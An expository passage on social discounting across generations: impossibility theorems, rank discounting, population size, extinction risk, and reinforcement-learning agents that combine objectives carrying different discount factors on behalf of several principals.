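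Market interest rates indicate how large the conflict is. Someone who can save at 6% a year will save until an extra dollar now is worth at least as much to them as an extra $1.06 a year later. Eden compares that rate with a social discount rate of 1.5%. Over the 60 years from age 20 to 80, M can be at most (1.015/1.06)⁶⁰, or 0.074, so the planner must consider $7.40 for a 20-year-old at least as good as $100 for an 80-year-old. (Eden uses an approximation that gives $6.) If people want to borrow and can't, the limit is lower.

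Using a longer time horizon only delays the problem. A planner can value today's old and young equally and still use an average social rate of 1.5% over 120 years. But under the same formula, the planner 60 years from now must value about 55 cents for a 20-year-old as much as $100 for an 80-year-old.

A planner who counts every generation's lifetime equally shifts consumption from the old to the young. The shift is smaller when people dislike uneven consumption more, which a higher γ represents. In Eden's calculations for people who discount their own future at 4% a year, 80-year-olds should consume about a tenth as much as 20-year-olds if γ is 1, and 79% as much if γ is 10.

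This inequality may seem less unfair over whole lives, since people get the larger share when young. But those already old when the policy begins lose consumption without having had the larger share in their youth. Later generations have higher lifetime utility by their own standards, but they still face a poor old age.

The benefits to later people can take a long time to outweigh this. In one of Eden's examples, a planner manages oil, coal and clean energy while emissions reduce future output. Eden compares the policies chosen under generational discount rates of 0.1% and 4%. Every age group consumes more under the 0.1% policy only from about 800 years ahead. After 2,000 years, 80-year-olds consume 13 times as much as under the 4% policy, and average consumption is 56 times as high.

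Eden contrasts this argument with work by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber, who compare people at birth and find the market rate largely irrelevant for the distant future. Eden compares people of different ages at the same date, so each generation's own saving decisions enter the calculation at every horizon. The choice between these comparisons is partly ethical, because it depends on whether a planner should care about equality between people at each moment or over their whole lives.

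Eden describes four possible responses. A planner could favor the young, discount the utilities of later generations, or overrule people's saving decisions on the ground that they save too little for their own good. The planner could also use different standards for different decisions, treating all ages equally in redistribution, giving full consideration to later generations in climate policy, and following people's own preferences about retirement. Maximizing a single objective can't produce all three of these policies.

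## Equal treatment, inequality and population size across generations

Feng and Ke's bound sets a minimum discount factor, and Ramsey's view that later welfare counts in full implies a factor of exactly 1. A planner who uses that factor has no pure time preference and builds the flood barrier. Other cases are harder, because an undiscounted sum over an endless future is often infinite. The planner also has to decide how much inequality between generations matters and whether a larger generation counts for more. Either decision can reduce the weight of later people, even when the planner doesn't discount by date of birth.

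### Why an undiscounted sum may fail to rank streams

Suppose the town enjoys 10 units of welfare every year forever. The undiscounted total is infinite, but it would also be infinite at 11 units a year, so the total doesn't show that 11 is better than 10. Ramsey avoided the problem by measuring how far welfare falls short of the best attainable level, which he called bliss, and minimizing the total shortfall. Shortfalls of 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, halving each time, add up to 16. But if welfare levels off even slightly below bliss, the total shortfall is infinite too.

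The overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, ranks one stream above another if its running total is higher from some date onwards. It ranks 11 units a year above 10. It also favors the barrier, because the running total for the town that builds it is one unit per person behind until year 100 and nine units ahead from then on.

The criterion gives no ranking if the lead keeps changing. Take these two streams:

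- A: 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …
- B: 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …

Stream A's running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, … and stream B's are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, …, so each stream leads in every other period. A more recent proposal by Adam Jonsson and Mark Voorneveld discounts both streams by a factor δ and then lets δ approach 1. A's discounted total minus B's is 1 − 2δ + 2δ² − …, which equals (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) and shrinks to zero, so A and B are equally good under this proposal. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) point out in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* that all criteria of this kind still leave some streams unranked.

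Even when a planner can rank every pair of plans, there may be no best one. David Gale described the problem of dividing a cake among infinitely many generations. Suppose each person's welfare is the square root of their share. One person eating the whole cake gets one unit. Four people with a quarter each get half a unit each, for a total of two, and a hundred people with a hundredth each get a total of ten. Dividing the cake equally among more people always increases the total, but dividing it equally among infinitely many would leave each of them with nothing.

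Kenneth Arrow used a similar example to argue for discounting. In it, only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up brings every later generation 0.001 units. Without discounting, the total gain eventually exceeds any cost, so the first generation should keep giving up more until it has almost nothing left. With Ann's factor of 0.99, the gains from each unit invested are worth only 0.099 units in total, so she would refuse the investment.

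### Equal treatment against sensitivity

Arrow took the logical case for discounting from Koopmans, whose work Diamond developed. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined what different sets of axioms imply about impatience. His impossibility result concerns a planner who can rank any two infinite streams of welfare, with welfare in each period between 0 and 1. No complete and transitive ranking meets all of the following conditions:

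- Equal treatment: exchanging the welfare levels of two generations leaves the stream equally good. The same then holds for rearranging any finite number of generations.
- Sensitivity: if no generation is worse off and at least one is better off, the stream is better.
- Continuity: tiny changes in welfare don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking. Here the distance between two streams is the largest difference between them in any single period.

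An example shows how these conditions conflict. Suppose generation 0 has a welfare of 1, and the welfare levels of later generations include every fraction from 0 to 1. Among these later generations are ten with levels of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If generation 0 falls to 0 and each of the ten rises by 0.1, the same eleven levels belong to different generations, so under equal treatment the new stream is exactly as good as the old one.

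The planner can repeat this with a hundred later generations that each gain 0.01, or with a million that each gain a millionth. Generation 0 drops from 1 to 0 each time, while the gains to the others become as small as we like. By continuity, the original stream must then be exactly as good as one in which generation 0 suffers the same loss and nobody else gains anything, but sensitivity requires that second stream to be worse.

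Giving up continuity isn't enough to reconcile equal treatment with sensitivity if the planner wants a numerical objective. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no function that assigns a real number to every infinite stream can satisfy both conditions, even if each generation's welfare can take only two values.

Their proof uses one stream for every real number r between 0 and 1. With all the fractions between 0 and 1 listed in some order, generation n in stream r has a welfare of 1 if the nth fraction is below r and 0 if it isn't. Raising one generation in stream r from 0 to 1 improves the stream, so its score must rise, and the old and new scores form the ends of an interval. For any number s greater than r, stream s has every 1 that stream r has, plus infinitely many more. Equal treatment and sensitivity therefore make stream s better than the improved version of stream r,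 so the intervals for r and s can't overlap. Each interval must then contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions, so there can't be a separate interval for every r.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can still satisfy equal treatment and sensitivity if it does not have to be expressed as a numerical score. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can define such a ranking explicitly, so a planner cannot apply one.

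Discounting is one way to avoid the conflict in these theorems, but it gives up equal treatment. The theorems don't show that welfare in year 100 matters less than welfare today. Chichilnisky and colleagues think Koopmans and Diamond originally had a single consumer's choices in mind. They also report that Diamond told Nicholas Stern that such results shouldn't settle whether to discount the welfare of future generations.

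### Chichilnisky's compromise

Discounting favors earlier generations over later ones, and it can also prevent distant generations from affecting a choice at all. Suppose welfare in each year lies between 0 and 1, and Ann, who uses an annual discount factor of 0.99, prefers one plan to another by one unit of discounted welfare. The years from 530 onwards have a combined weight of about 0.49. Even if welfare in all those years fell from 1 to 0 under her preferred plan and rose from 0 to 1 under the other, the difference between the plans would shrink by only about 0.97 units, so nothing that happens from year 530 onwards can change her choice.

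Chichilnisky, in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, calls this a dictatorship of the present. A ranking is a dictatorship of the present if, for every strict preference between two streams, there is a date after which no change in welfare could reverse that preference. Under a dictatorship of the future, changes to the welfare of any finite number of early generations do not affect the ranking. An example is a planner who considers only the level at which welfare eventually settles. Chichilnisky requires an objective to avoid both dictatorships and to be sensitive to the welfare of every generation.

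One objective that qualifies is

W = (1 − ω)(u₀ + βu₁ + β²u₂ + …) + ω × long-run welfare

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. If welfare never settles, the planner can use a mixture of the highest and lowest levels to which it keeps returning. The discounted sum protects the near generations and the other term protects the limit. Exchanging the welfare of years 1 and 100 still changes the value of W, so the compromise satisfies sensitivity by giving up equal treatment. A single generation in year 1,000 also gains nothing from the long-run term, since one generation's welfare never affects the limit.

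Asheim and Ekeland (2016) object that the criterion is time-inconsistent and has no optimal solution in Ramsey's model of saving. Both problems also arise in a simpler case. Suppose the town gets 50 units of welfare a year, and can give up 30 units in any one year to gain one extra unit in every year after that. With Ben's discount factor of 0.95, the later gains are worth 19 units in the year of the sacrifice, a net loss of 11 units. The table gives the two terms equal weight and omits the common factor of one half.

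| Year of the sacrifice | Change in discounted sum | Change in long-run welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11 | +1 | −10 |
| 50 | −0.85 | +1 | +0.15 |
| 100 | −0.07 | +1 | +0.93 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delaying the sacrifice always improves the total, but delaying it forever loses the gain, so no date is best. A planner who chooses year 100 will also want to wait another century when that year comes, because acting immediately will then look like a loss of 10.

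Asheim and Ekeland respond by treating the generations as players in a game, where each generation anticipates the decisions of later ones. If the initial stock of capital is highly productive, the only equilibrium path is the one that is optimal under ordinary discounting, so the weight on the limit doesn't affect what any generation does.

### Discounting goods when later people are richer

Under the Ramsey formula, r = δ + ηg, a planner may discount future goods heavily even if pure time preference, δ, is zero. If the elasticity of marginal utility, η, is 1.5 and consumption per person, g, grows by 2% a year, the discount rate, r, is 3%. After a century of such growth, people consume about 7.2 times as much as people today, so an extra pound adds about 5% (7.2⁻¹·⁵) as much to their welfare as it would today. A benefit of £1,000 in year 100 is then worth about £51 today, although the welfare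 of the people who receive it counts in full.

If growth stops, the rate is zero and the £1,000 keeps its full value. If consumption shrinks by 1% a year, the rate is about −1.5% and the same benefit is worth about £4,500. The rate therefore depends partly on what the planner does. As Chichilnisky and colleagues note, a policy that allows severe climate damage could make later people poor, and a planner who takes a fixed discount rate from today's markets would not account for this.

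The choice of elasticity also affects how much the living have to save. Arrow was one of the economists who favored some pure time preference because of this burden. In the simplest growth model, where all income comes from capital with a constant return, a planner with zero pure time preference saves one divided by the elasticity. That is 67% of income at an elasticity of 1.5, 50% at 2 and 33% at 3. With a 5% return and an elasticity of 1.5, a pure time preference of 1% lowers the share only from 67% to 53%. Stronger concern for the poorer, earlier generations can therefore reduce the burden at least as effectively as discounting, and it won't reduce the protection of later people who turn out to be poorer. (Arrow still thought the case for limiting carbon emissions strong enough to survive any disagreement about pure time preference.)

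Average consumption can also grow while some people gain nothing. If everyone starts with the same consumption, average consumption grows by 2% a year, and all the growth goes to half the population, then £1,000 shared equally in year 100 is worth about £510 instead of £51, because half of it goes to people no richer than we are. The discount rate falls from 3% to about 0.7%. Yamaguchi (2018), in *Intergenerational Discounting with Intragenerational Inequality in Consumption and the Environment*, separates the effect of growth from the effect of distribution. In his numerical examples, which also allow for population change and unequal access to a good environment, distribution may lower the rate by 1–3%.

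### Weights that depend on rank

The Ramsey formula doesn't affect the barrier's ten units, because they already measure welfare. A planner can also dislike inequality in welfare itself. *Justifying social discounting* (Zuber and Asheim, 2011) proposes a rule that weights each generation by its rank from worst off to best off. The worst-off generation has a weight of 1, the next β, the one after that β², and so on.

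Suppose three generations have welfare levels of 4, 8 and 12 and β is 0.9. The rank-discounted value is 4 + 7.2 + 9.72 = 20.92, regardless of the order in which the generations live. Ordinary discounting also gives 20.92 if welfare rises over time, but it gives 22.44 if welfare falls from 12 to 4, so it ranks the falling stream higher. The two rules give the same value for any stream in which welfare never falls. For other streams, rank discounting can give a later generation more weight than an earlier one.

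The maximin rule, which John Rawls made famous, gives all the weight to the worst-off. The table applies four rules to the barrier, treating each year's residents as one generation. Without the flood or the barrier, welfare would be 50 units every year in the level town, while in the growing town it would start at 50 and rise by one unit a year. Both discounting rules use Ben's factor of 0.95, and building the barrier still reduces welfare by one unit.

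| Rule | Benefit in the level town | Benefit in the growing town |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted total | 10 (builds) | 10 (builds) |
| Discounting by date | 0.06 (rejects) | 0.06 (rejects) |
| Discounting by rank | 10 (builds) | 0.08 (rejects) |
| Maximin | Lowest welfare rises from 40 to 49 (builds) | Lowest welfare falls from 50 to 49 (rejects) |

In the level town, the flood would make the residents of year 100 the worst off of all, so rank discounting counts their loss in full. In the growing town, the flood would reduce their welfare from 150 to 140, still far above that of anyone alive today. Rank discounting then treats them almost exactly as Ben does, but because they are better off.

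Rank discounting and maximin differ when a flood does more damage. Suppose it would reduce welfare in the growing town from 150 to 60. Under rank discounting, preventing this is worth about 11.3 units, so the town builds the barrier. Maximin still rejects it, because the flood victims would be better off than today's residents, who would have to pay for it. If a poor first generation follows maximin, it never invests to make its descendants richer than itself, so they may stay poor.

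Arrow and Robert Solow first applied maximin to saving in the 1970s. In many of the models that Chichilnisky and colleagues review, the rule leads to the same welfare for every generation. An economy that lives partly off oil can achieve this by investing all its oil income in new capital. But maximin can fail badly over an endless future. If welfare is 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, it eventually falls below any positive level. Doubling everyone's welfare doesn't change that, so maximin treats the doubled stream as no better.

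Rank discounting also limits the sacrifice that gains to later generations can justify. Suppose the present generation is the worst off and could give up one unit so that every later generation gains the same small amount. With enough later generations, this sacrifice increases an undiscounted sum however small the gain, but it is never an improvement under maximin. With a rank factor of 0.95, all later generations together have at most 19 times the present generation's weight, so each must gain more than about 0.053 units to justify the sacrifice. Zuber and Asheim also find that when later generations are better off, societies with a stronger dislike of inequality have higher discount rates.

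Basu and Mitra's theorem still applies, because rank discounting produces a numerical score and treats generations equally. The rule must therefore be insensitive to some generations. If the first generation has 10 units of welfare and every later generation has 1, the first comes after infinitely many others in the ranking and has zero weight, so raising its welfare from 10 to 11 does not change the score.

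A more practical difficulty is that people whom a choice doesn't affect can change its result. Suppose the rank factor is 0.9 and the planner can give either one unit to a generation with welfare 20 or 1.2 units to a generation with welfare 30. If no other generation's welfare lies between theirs, the larger gift counts 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as much as the smaller one, so the planner makes the larger gift. If five generations lie between them, the larger gift counts only 1.2 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.64, times as much, so the planner makes the smaller gift, even though neither gift affects those five generations.

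### Counting people or counting generations

So far each generation has counted as one unit, whatever its size. If the town's population grows by 1% a year, 1,000 residents become about 2,705 after a century. A planner who averages welfare within each generation and then adds the averages gives each present resident a weight of 1/1,000 and each later resident a weight of about 1/2,705, which is about 37% as much. Ann's discount factor would produce almost the same relative weight, although the planner has no pure time preference. If the population shrinks by 1% a year instead, each resident after a century has about 2.7 times a present resident's weight.

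A planner who adds up everybody's welfare gives each person the same weight, so larger generations count for more. This can determine whether the town builds the barrier. With a discount factor of 0.97 and population growth of 1% a year, the barrier's benefit-cost ratio is 0.48 if the planner averages welfare within generations and 1.29 if the planner adds up individuals' welfare.

Summing the average welfare of each generation also makes the objective depend on how people are divided among generations. Suppose 1,000 people will each have 50 units of welfare. If they all live in one generation, the sum of averages is 50. If they live in ten successive generations of 100, it is 500, even though each person's welfare is the same.

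The main objection to the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A million people with 100 units of welfare each have a total of 100 million. The total view ranks a population of 101 million people with one unit each above them because its total is higher, even if one unit means a life barely worth living. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson avoid this by subtracting a critical level from each person's welfare before adding. With a critical level of 5, the large population has a negative value. But the planner then has to count adding someone with 4 units as a loss, even if that person is glad to be alive and nobody else is affected.

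Chichilnisky and colleagues instead set zero welfare at the level where an impartial judge would think that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Lives below that level have negative welfare, so a large population of them lowers the total. This avoids the repugnant conclusion only if the judge sets zero well above the level below which a person would prefer never to have lived, and the approach then has the same drawback as the critical level.

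They also derive the total view from a choice made in ignorance of who one will be. The chooser has an equal chance of becoming any one of a fixed, very large number of potential people, including those who never exist and so have zero welfare. Expected welfare is then total welfare divided by that fixed number, so the option with the highest expected welfare also has the highest total. Many defenders of the average view would reject the assumption that a person who never exists has missed out.

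Maximizing average welfare over everyone who ever lives avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it can favor adding miserable lives. If everyone is in agony at −10, adding people at −9 raises the average. The average also includes people who died long ago. Suppose 100 people once lived with 20 units each and 10 people live now with 60 units each. A child who would have 40 units lowers the average of the living but raises the average of everyone so far, which is about 23.6 without the child. Whether to have a child today therefore depends on how well people lived in the distant past. If the planner avoids this by dropping the dead from the calculation as time passes, later decisions can contradict earlier plans.

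Asheim and Zuber extend rank discounting to populations of variable size and find that it avoids the repugnant conclusion even when the critical level is zero. With a rank factor of 0.95, any number of people with one unit each have a combined value of at most 20, while a million people with 100 units each have a combined value of about 2,000. (A planner ranking individuals would need a factor much closer to 1, but the combined value would still have a maximum.) Adding one person with a single unit to the well-off million reduces the value to about 1,901, because the newcomer takes the first rank and moves everyone else down one. Under this rule, too, adding a life that is worth living and harms nobody can therefore count as a loss.

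### The chance that no one will exist

Stern discounts welfare only for the chance that later generations won't exist, which is compatible with giving equal weight to everyone who does exist. James Mirrlees had suggested discounting for this reason in 1967. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the barrier's ten units are worth about nine.

Extinction risk can also make the undiscounted sum finite. Chichilnisky and colleagues prove that expected total welfare is well defined if each person's welfare has an upper and a lower limit and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. With a constant population and an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity's expected future is 1,000 years, counting the present one. A planner can then use expected totals to compare two welfare streams that would both have infinite totals over an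 endless future.

The condition about population fails if, for example, the population grows by 1% a year and the annual risk of extinction is 0.1%. The expected number of people then rises by about 0.9% a year, and the sum is infinite again. Until growth slows or the risk increases, later generations should also get more total weight than earlier ones. People alive in year 100 would together have about 2.4 times the weight of people alive today, even after allowing for the chance that they won't exist.

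There may also be some chance that extinction never comes. For this case, Chichilnisky and colleagues suggest reinterpreting the weight ω in the mixed objective as the probability of an endless future, and the term it multiplies as a measure of how good that future would be. The discounted part covers the futures that end. This gives the planner a reason to choose a particular ω, but a planner who cares about the limit may still always prefer to postpone a sacrifice.

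A planner may be able to change the risk of extinction, unlike pure time preference. Suppose the population and each year's welfare stay constant and a policy halves the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.05%. For a planner with no pure time preference, this doubles expected total welfare, because it raises the expected length of the future from 1,000 years to 2,000. For a planner who also applies Ben's factor of 0.95, the same policy raises the expected discounted total by less than 1%. A planner who includes the risk in a fixed discount rate would count no benefit from reducing it.

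Nobody knows the annual risk precisely. Suppose it is 0.01% or 1%, with equal probability. The chance of surviving 100 years is then about 68%, the average of 99.0% and 36.6%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 45%. The effective discount rate starts at about 0.5% a year and falls towards 0.01%, just as the town's rate falls when it adds Ann's and Ben's valuations.

The planner can nevertheless keep to the original plan without giving up any principle of fairness. If people are still there in year 100, their survival is evidence that the risk was low. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each level of risk by the chance of surviving that long under it, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This raises the probability of the lower risk from 50% to 73%. Millner and Heal's rule uses the same formula to change people's weights. Changing Ada's and Bertha's weights needed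 a moral justification, but here the planner changes the probabilities only because survival has provided evidence about the risk.

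## Artificial agents that combine rewards with different discount factors

The planner can also be an artificial agent. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train such agents. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action, which brings a numerical reward and leads to a new state. Its task is to maximize the sum of its rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor once for each step of delay. The rewards and the discount factor together define the goal, so changing the factor can change which behavior is best.

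The discount factor also effectively limits how far ahead the agent looks and makes the problem easier to solve, as Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) note in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*. An engineer who picks 0.99 per step for these reasons also decides that a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% as much as the same reward now.

When an agent has several objectives, designers usually give each one its own reward but the same discount factor, as in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *It's a matter of timescale* (2026). But the objectives may come from people who discount differently, such as a couple who share a household robot. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) objects that earlier work assumed equal discounting without justification, and asks what happens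 without that assumption.

The answer depends on whether rewards are Markovian, meaning they depend only on the current state and action. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) gives the example of a diner who wants dessert after the main course. If the state doesn't record whether the main course has been served, no Markovian reward can express this preference. Adding that information to the state makes the reward Markovian.

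### Playing today and working tomorrow

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between play and work at every step, and its situation never changes. Play brings a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work brings a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the discounted rewards from play and work.

| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
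|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The agent plans to play once and then work. At the next step it faces the same choice, adds the two values again and makes the same plan. It therefore plays forever and gets 1.00, the lowest total in the table.

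This is the present bias of a weighted sum. For the current step, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. For the next step, as valued now, play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the agent always wants to start working one step later. Pitis, Bailey and Ba connect the result to human procrastination in *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, an earlier version presented at a workshop on machine learning safety. The example shows that two consistent motives can together produce procrastination, but not that people procrastinate for this reason. Nor is it evidence about deployed AI systems, which may not recalculate their plans in this way.

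Choosing a different Markovian reward would not solve the problem, because no such reward makes "play once, then work" the only best plan, whatever discount factor the agent uses. The state never changes, so the rewards for playing and working are both fixed. If one reward is higher, the best plan is to choose that action every time. If they are equal, every plan is equally good.

Applying one discount factor to both original rewards removes the inconsistency, but the agent still never chooses to work, because playing forever is worth more than working forever. The values are 5 and 3 at a shared factor of 0.9, and 1 and 0.6 at a factor of 0.5.

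Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, the idea that a discounted sum of Markovian rewards can describe any goal. Pitis thinks the conflict tests the limits of this hypothesis, because most general tasks combine several objectives.

Mathematicians had studied such sums much earlier. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1991) shows that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal strategy depends only on the current state from a certain date onwards. "Play once, then work" is a strategy of this kind. The journal version adds that strategies that ignore the date can fall short of the best value by a fixed amount, even if they choose actions at random. In Pitis's example, an agent that plays with the same probability x at every step gets 3 − 2x, which is at most 3.00 (when x = 0), or 0.20 less than the best plan gets.

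### Why no Markovian combination works

Pitis then asks whether some other way of combining the objectives would avoid the problem, and sets out five conditions:

- Expected utility: each individual ranking follows the expected-utility axioms, and so does the combined ranking.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks two ways of continuing after an action in the same order before and after taking that action. The individual rankings must meet this condition too.
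- Pareto indifference: if every individual finds two options equally good, the agent does too.
- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any individual preferences that meet the conditions above, including preferences with different discount factors.
- Sensitivity: changing any one individual's preferences can change the combined ranking.

By his theorem, no combined ranking meets all five conditions if the agent has at least three distinct policies (rules for choosing actions), none of which is a random mixture of the other two. The theorem also covers discount factors that vary with the state and action.

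Pareto indifference is weaker than unanimity because it doesn't require the agent to prefer what everyone prefers. Pitis chose it to allow for deviant preferences. If one person is a sociopath and everyone else is indifferent, the agent may choose the opposite of what the sociopath wants.

In the proof, Harsanyi's theorem requires the agent's value to be a sum of individual values with fixed weights. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to value a plan as the current reward plus a discount factor times the value of whatever follows. The play and work example, with equal weights, shows why the agent's value can't meet both requirements.

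"Play once, then work" and a fair coin toss between always playing and always working are both worth 0.5 in play. In work, the first is worth 2.7 and the second 1.5, so the agent prefers the first by 1.2. If the agent first takes the same action in both cases, the difference in work shrinks to 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and the difference in play is still zero. The agent must therefore discount by a factor of 0.9.

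The next comparison is between "play once, then work" and a lottery with a 90% chance of always working and a 10% chance of always playing. Both are worth 2.7 in work, but in play the first is worth 0.5 and the second 0.1. Adding the same action before each option halves the difference in play from 0.4 to 0.2, so the agent must discount by a factor of 0.5, but it can't use both 0.9 and 0.5 for the same step.

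The result closely resembles Jackson and Yariv's theorem about planners. In Pitis's framework, the combined ranking depends on the agent's current state but not on the date or earlier events, so the agent applies the same ranking whenever it returns to a state. Because this makes the ranking time-invariant, dynamic consistency has much the same effect as Jackson and Yariv's stronger condition. Their planner could still copy one person's discount factor, but the sensitivity condition prevents Pitis's agent from ignoring everyone else. Unlike Jackson and Yariv, Pitis doesn't assume that people share a stream of consumption, but he does require the combined ranking to follow expected utility.

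Pitis also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, since Harsanyi's theorem fails when people hold different beliefs. He suggests applying the agent's own probabilities to everyone's preferences, which makes most sense if the agent is better informed than the people it serves. He then asks, without answering, whether the agent might similarly apply an objective time preference to everyone, if one exists. This would remove the conflict, but only by overruling how people discount.

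### One extra number for each objective

Pitis resolves the conflict by letting the combined reward depend on the past. The agent stores an extra number for each objective as its weight. After each step, it multiplies each weight by the objective's discount factor, just as Millner and Heal's time-consistent planner updates people's weights.

| Step | Weight on play | Weight on work | Weighted reward from playing | Weighted reward from working |
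|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

The agent now plays at step 0 and works from step 1 on, which gives it the full 3.20. Its combined reward is no longer Markovian in the original state, because the same action earns different rewards at different steps. If the designer adds the weights to the state, the reward becomes Markovian again and the agent can still use standard learning methods.

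The theory lets a designer choose almost any discount factor for the combined objective and adjust the weights to match. At every step, the designer multiplies each objective's weight by its own discount factor divided by the combined factor. With a combined factor of 0.9, work's weight stays at 1 and play's shrinks by a factor of 0.56 per step. With a combined factor of 0.5, play's weight stays at 1 and work's grows by a factor of 1.8 per step. Both versions lead to the same decisions, so the combined factor alone doesn't show how much the agent values the future. The higher factor has the practical advantage of keeping the weights from growing without limit.

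The axioms don't determine the initial weights either. If play started with a weight of 0.5 and work with a weight of 1, the agent would never play.

### A hotel with two owners

Bahmani and colleagues study what such an agent has to remember when it acts for several people, whom they call principals. In one example, a manager runs a hotel for two owners, a patient one with a discount factor of 2/3 a year and an impatient one with a discount factor of 1/3. The hotel earns each owner $3 million a year. In any year, the manager can instead expand the hotel, which costs each owner $1 million that year and earns each of them $6 million a year afterwards.

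| Years before expanding | Value to patient owner ($ million) | Value to impatient owner ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The total is highest if the manager waits two years and then expands. If the manager delays the expansion from year 0 to year 1, the patient owner loses 0.67 and the impatient owner gains 1.67. With each further year of delay, the loss shrinks by a third and the gain by two thirds. Delaying from year 2 to year 3 would lower the total, because the patient owner would lose 0.30 and the impatient owner would gain only 0.19.

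A manager who adds up the owners' values again every year always decides to wait two more years, so the hotel never expands, which is the outcome the impatient owner likes most. A manager who keeps to the original plan waits two years and then does what the patient owner wants.

A manager who ignores the date could instead expand with a fixed probability each year. A probability of one quarter gives a total of 13.67, which is better than expanding at once or never, but worse than waiting exactly two years. (Bahmani and colleagues attach the one quarter to staying put, which would give only 13.25.)

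They prove that an agent can always maximize the total with a strategy that needs only the current state and a count of the steps taken so far. Their algorithm finds the strategy in two stages:

- It works out what is best for the most patient principal and uses the other principals' preferences, in order of patience, to break ties. The agent will eventually follow this long-term strategy.
- It works backwards through the early steps to find where departing from the long-term strategy raises the total.

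The early stage can be long if the discount factors are close together. Suppose a choice always gives Ben a gain 100 times as large as Ann's loss, measured at the time of the choice. If Ben's annual discount factor is 0.95 and Ann's is 0.99, the agent will side with Ben through year 111 and with Ann after that.

The algorithm's running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem unless the discount factors are extremely close together. Finding the best strategy that ignores the date is NP-hard even with just two principals who receive identical rewards, so no fast method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. Designers who leave out the counter to keep things simple therefore get a worse result and may also have a harder problem to solve.

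Bahmani and colleagues measured the algorithm's running time on randomly generated problems, some with about 100 principals. They did not test it with a trained agent or real people's preferences. The weights are an input to the algorithm, so its results can't show that following the most patient principal is fair.

### When the first period rules forever

Pitis raises an objection to his own remedy. A fully consistent agent always acts on the preferences of the first period, just as the weight rule would bind the town's later residents to weights set before they were born. By step 10 of the play and work example, play has only about 0.3% of the total weight, so the agent would keep working even if new owners wanted it to play once first. This is a serious defect for systems that serve "multiple generations of principals", which the abstract of Pitis's paper mentions.

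One of the two compromises he describes is N-step commitment, in which the agent keeps to a plan for N steps before it combines the preferences again. Suppose the agent in the example returns to equal weights every N steps, so it plays once at the start of each block and works for the rest. Judged by the first period's preferences, the result is worth 1.00 if N is 1, 2.09 if N is 2 and 3.04 if N is 10. Longer commitments bring the value closer to 3.20, but people who arrive in the middle of a block wait longer before their preferences count.

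The other compromise is historical discounting, in which the influence of earlier periods fades gradually instead of ending on a fixed date. At a setting of 1, the agent is fully consistent and gets the full 3.20, which is the first period's valuation of its favorite plan. Lower settings trade some consistency for fairness between generations. Comparing settings by the first period's valuation shows what that period loses, but not what later periods gain.

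A designer can't use the axioms to choose an N or a setting, because both compromises violate dynamic consistency. The choice depends on how much authority earlier people should have over later ones.

Klassen and colleagues cite Pitis's result in arguing that designers should judge how well an AI system serves different people over time, not just at a single moment. Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, an evaluator counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food. The evaluator then multiplies the counts from all the checks, so neglecting any friend at any stage lowers the whole score. This method directly protects people in later periods, whereas Pitis's weights protect only the original balance between objectives. Klassen and colleagues leave open which people's values should guide the system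 at which times.

A system that evens out benefits over time has to remember what people have already received. Pitis's weights, like the planner's weight rule, don't record this when the discount factors are constant. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) proposes a record in which past benefits gradually count for less. At each step, the agent multiplies each person's record by a factor such as 0.9 and adds that person's latest benefit.

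Suppose one person is alone for ten steps and receives one unit at each, and then a second person joins. An agent that counts all past units in full and always helps whoever has received less will give the newcomer the next ten units. Kumar and Yeoh think this can be unfair to the first person, who took nothing from anybody while alone. If the agent instead discounts past units by a factor of 0.9 per step, the first person's ten units count as about 6.5 when the newcomer arrives, and the newcomer catches up after five steps.

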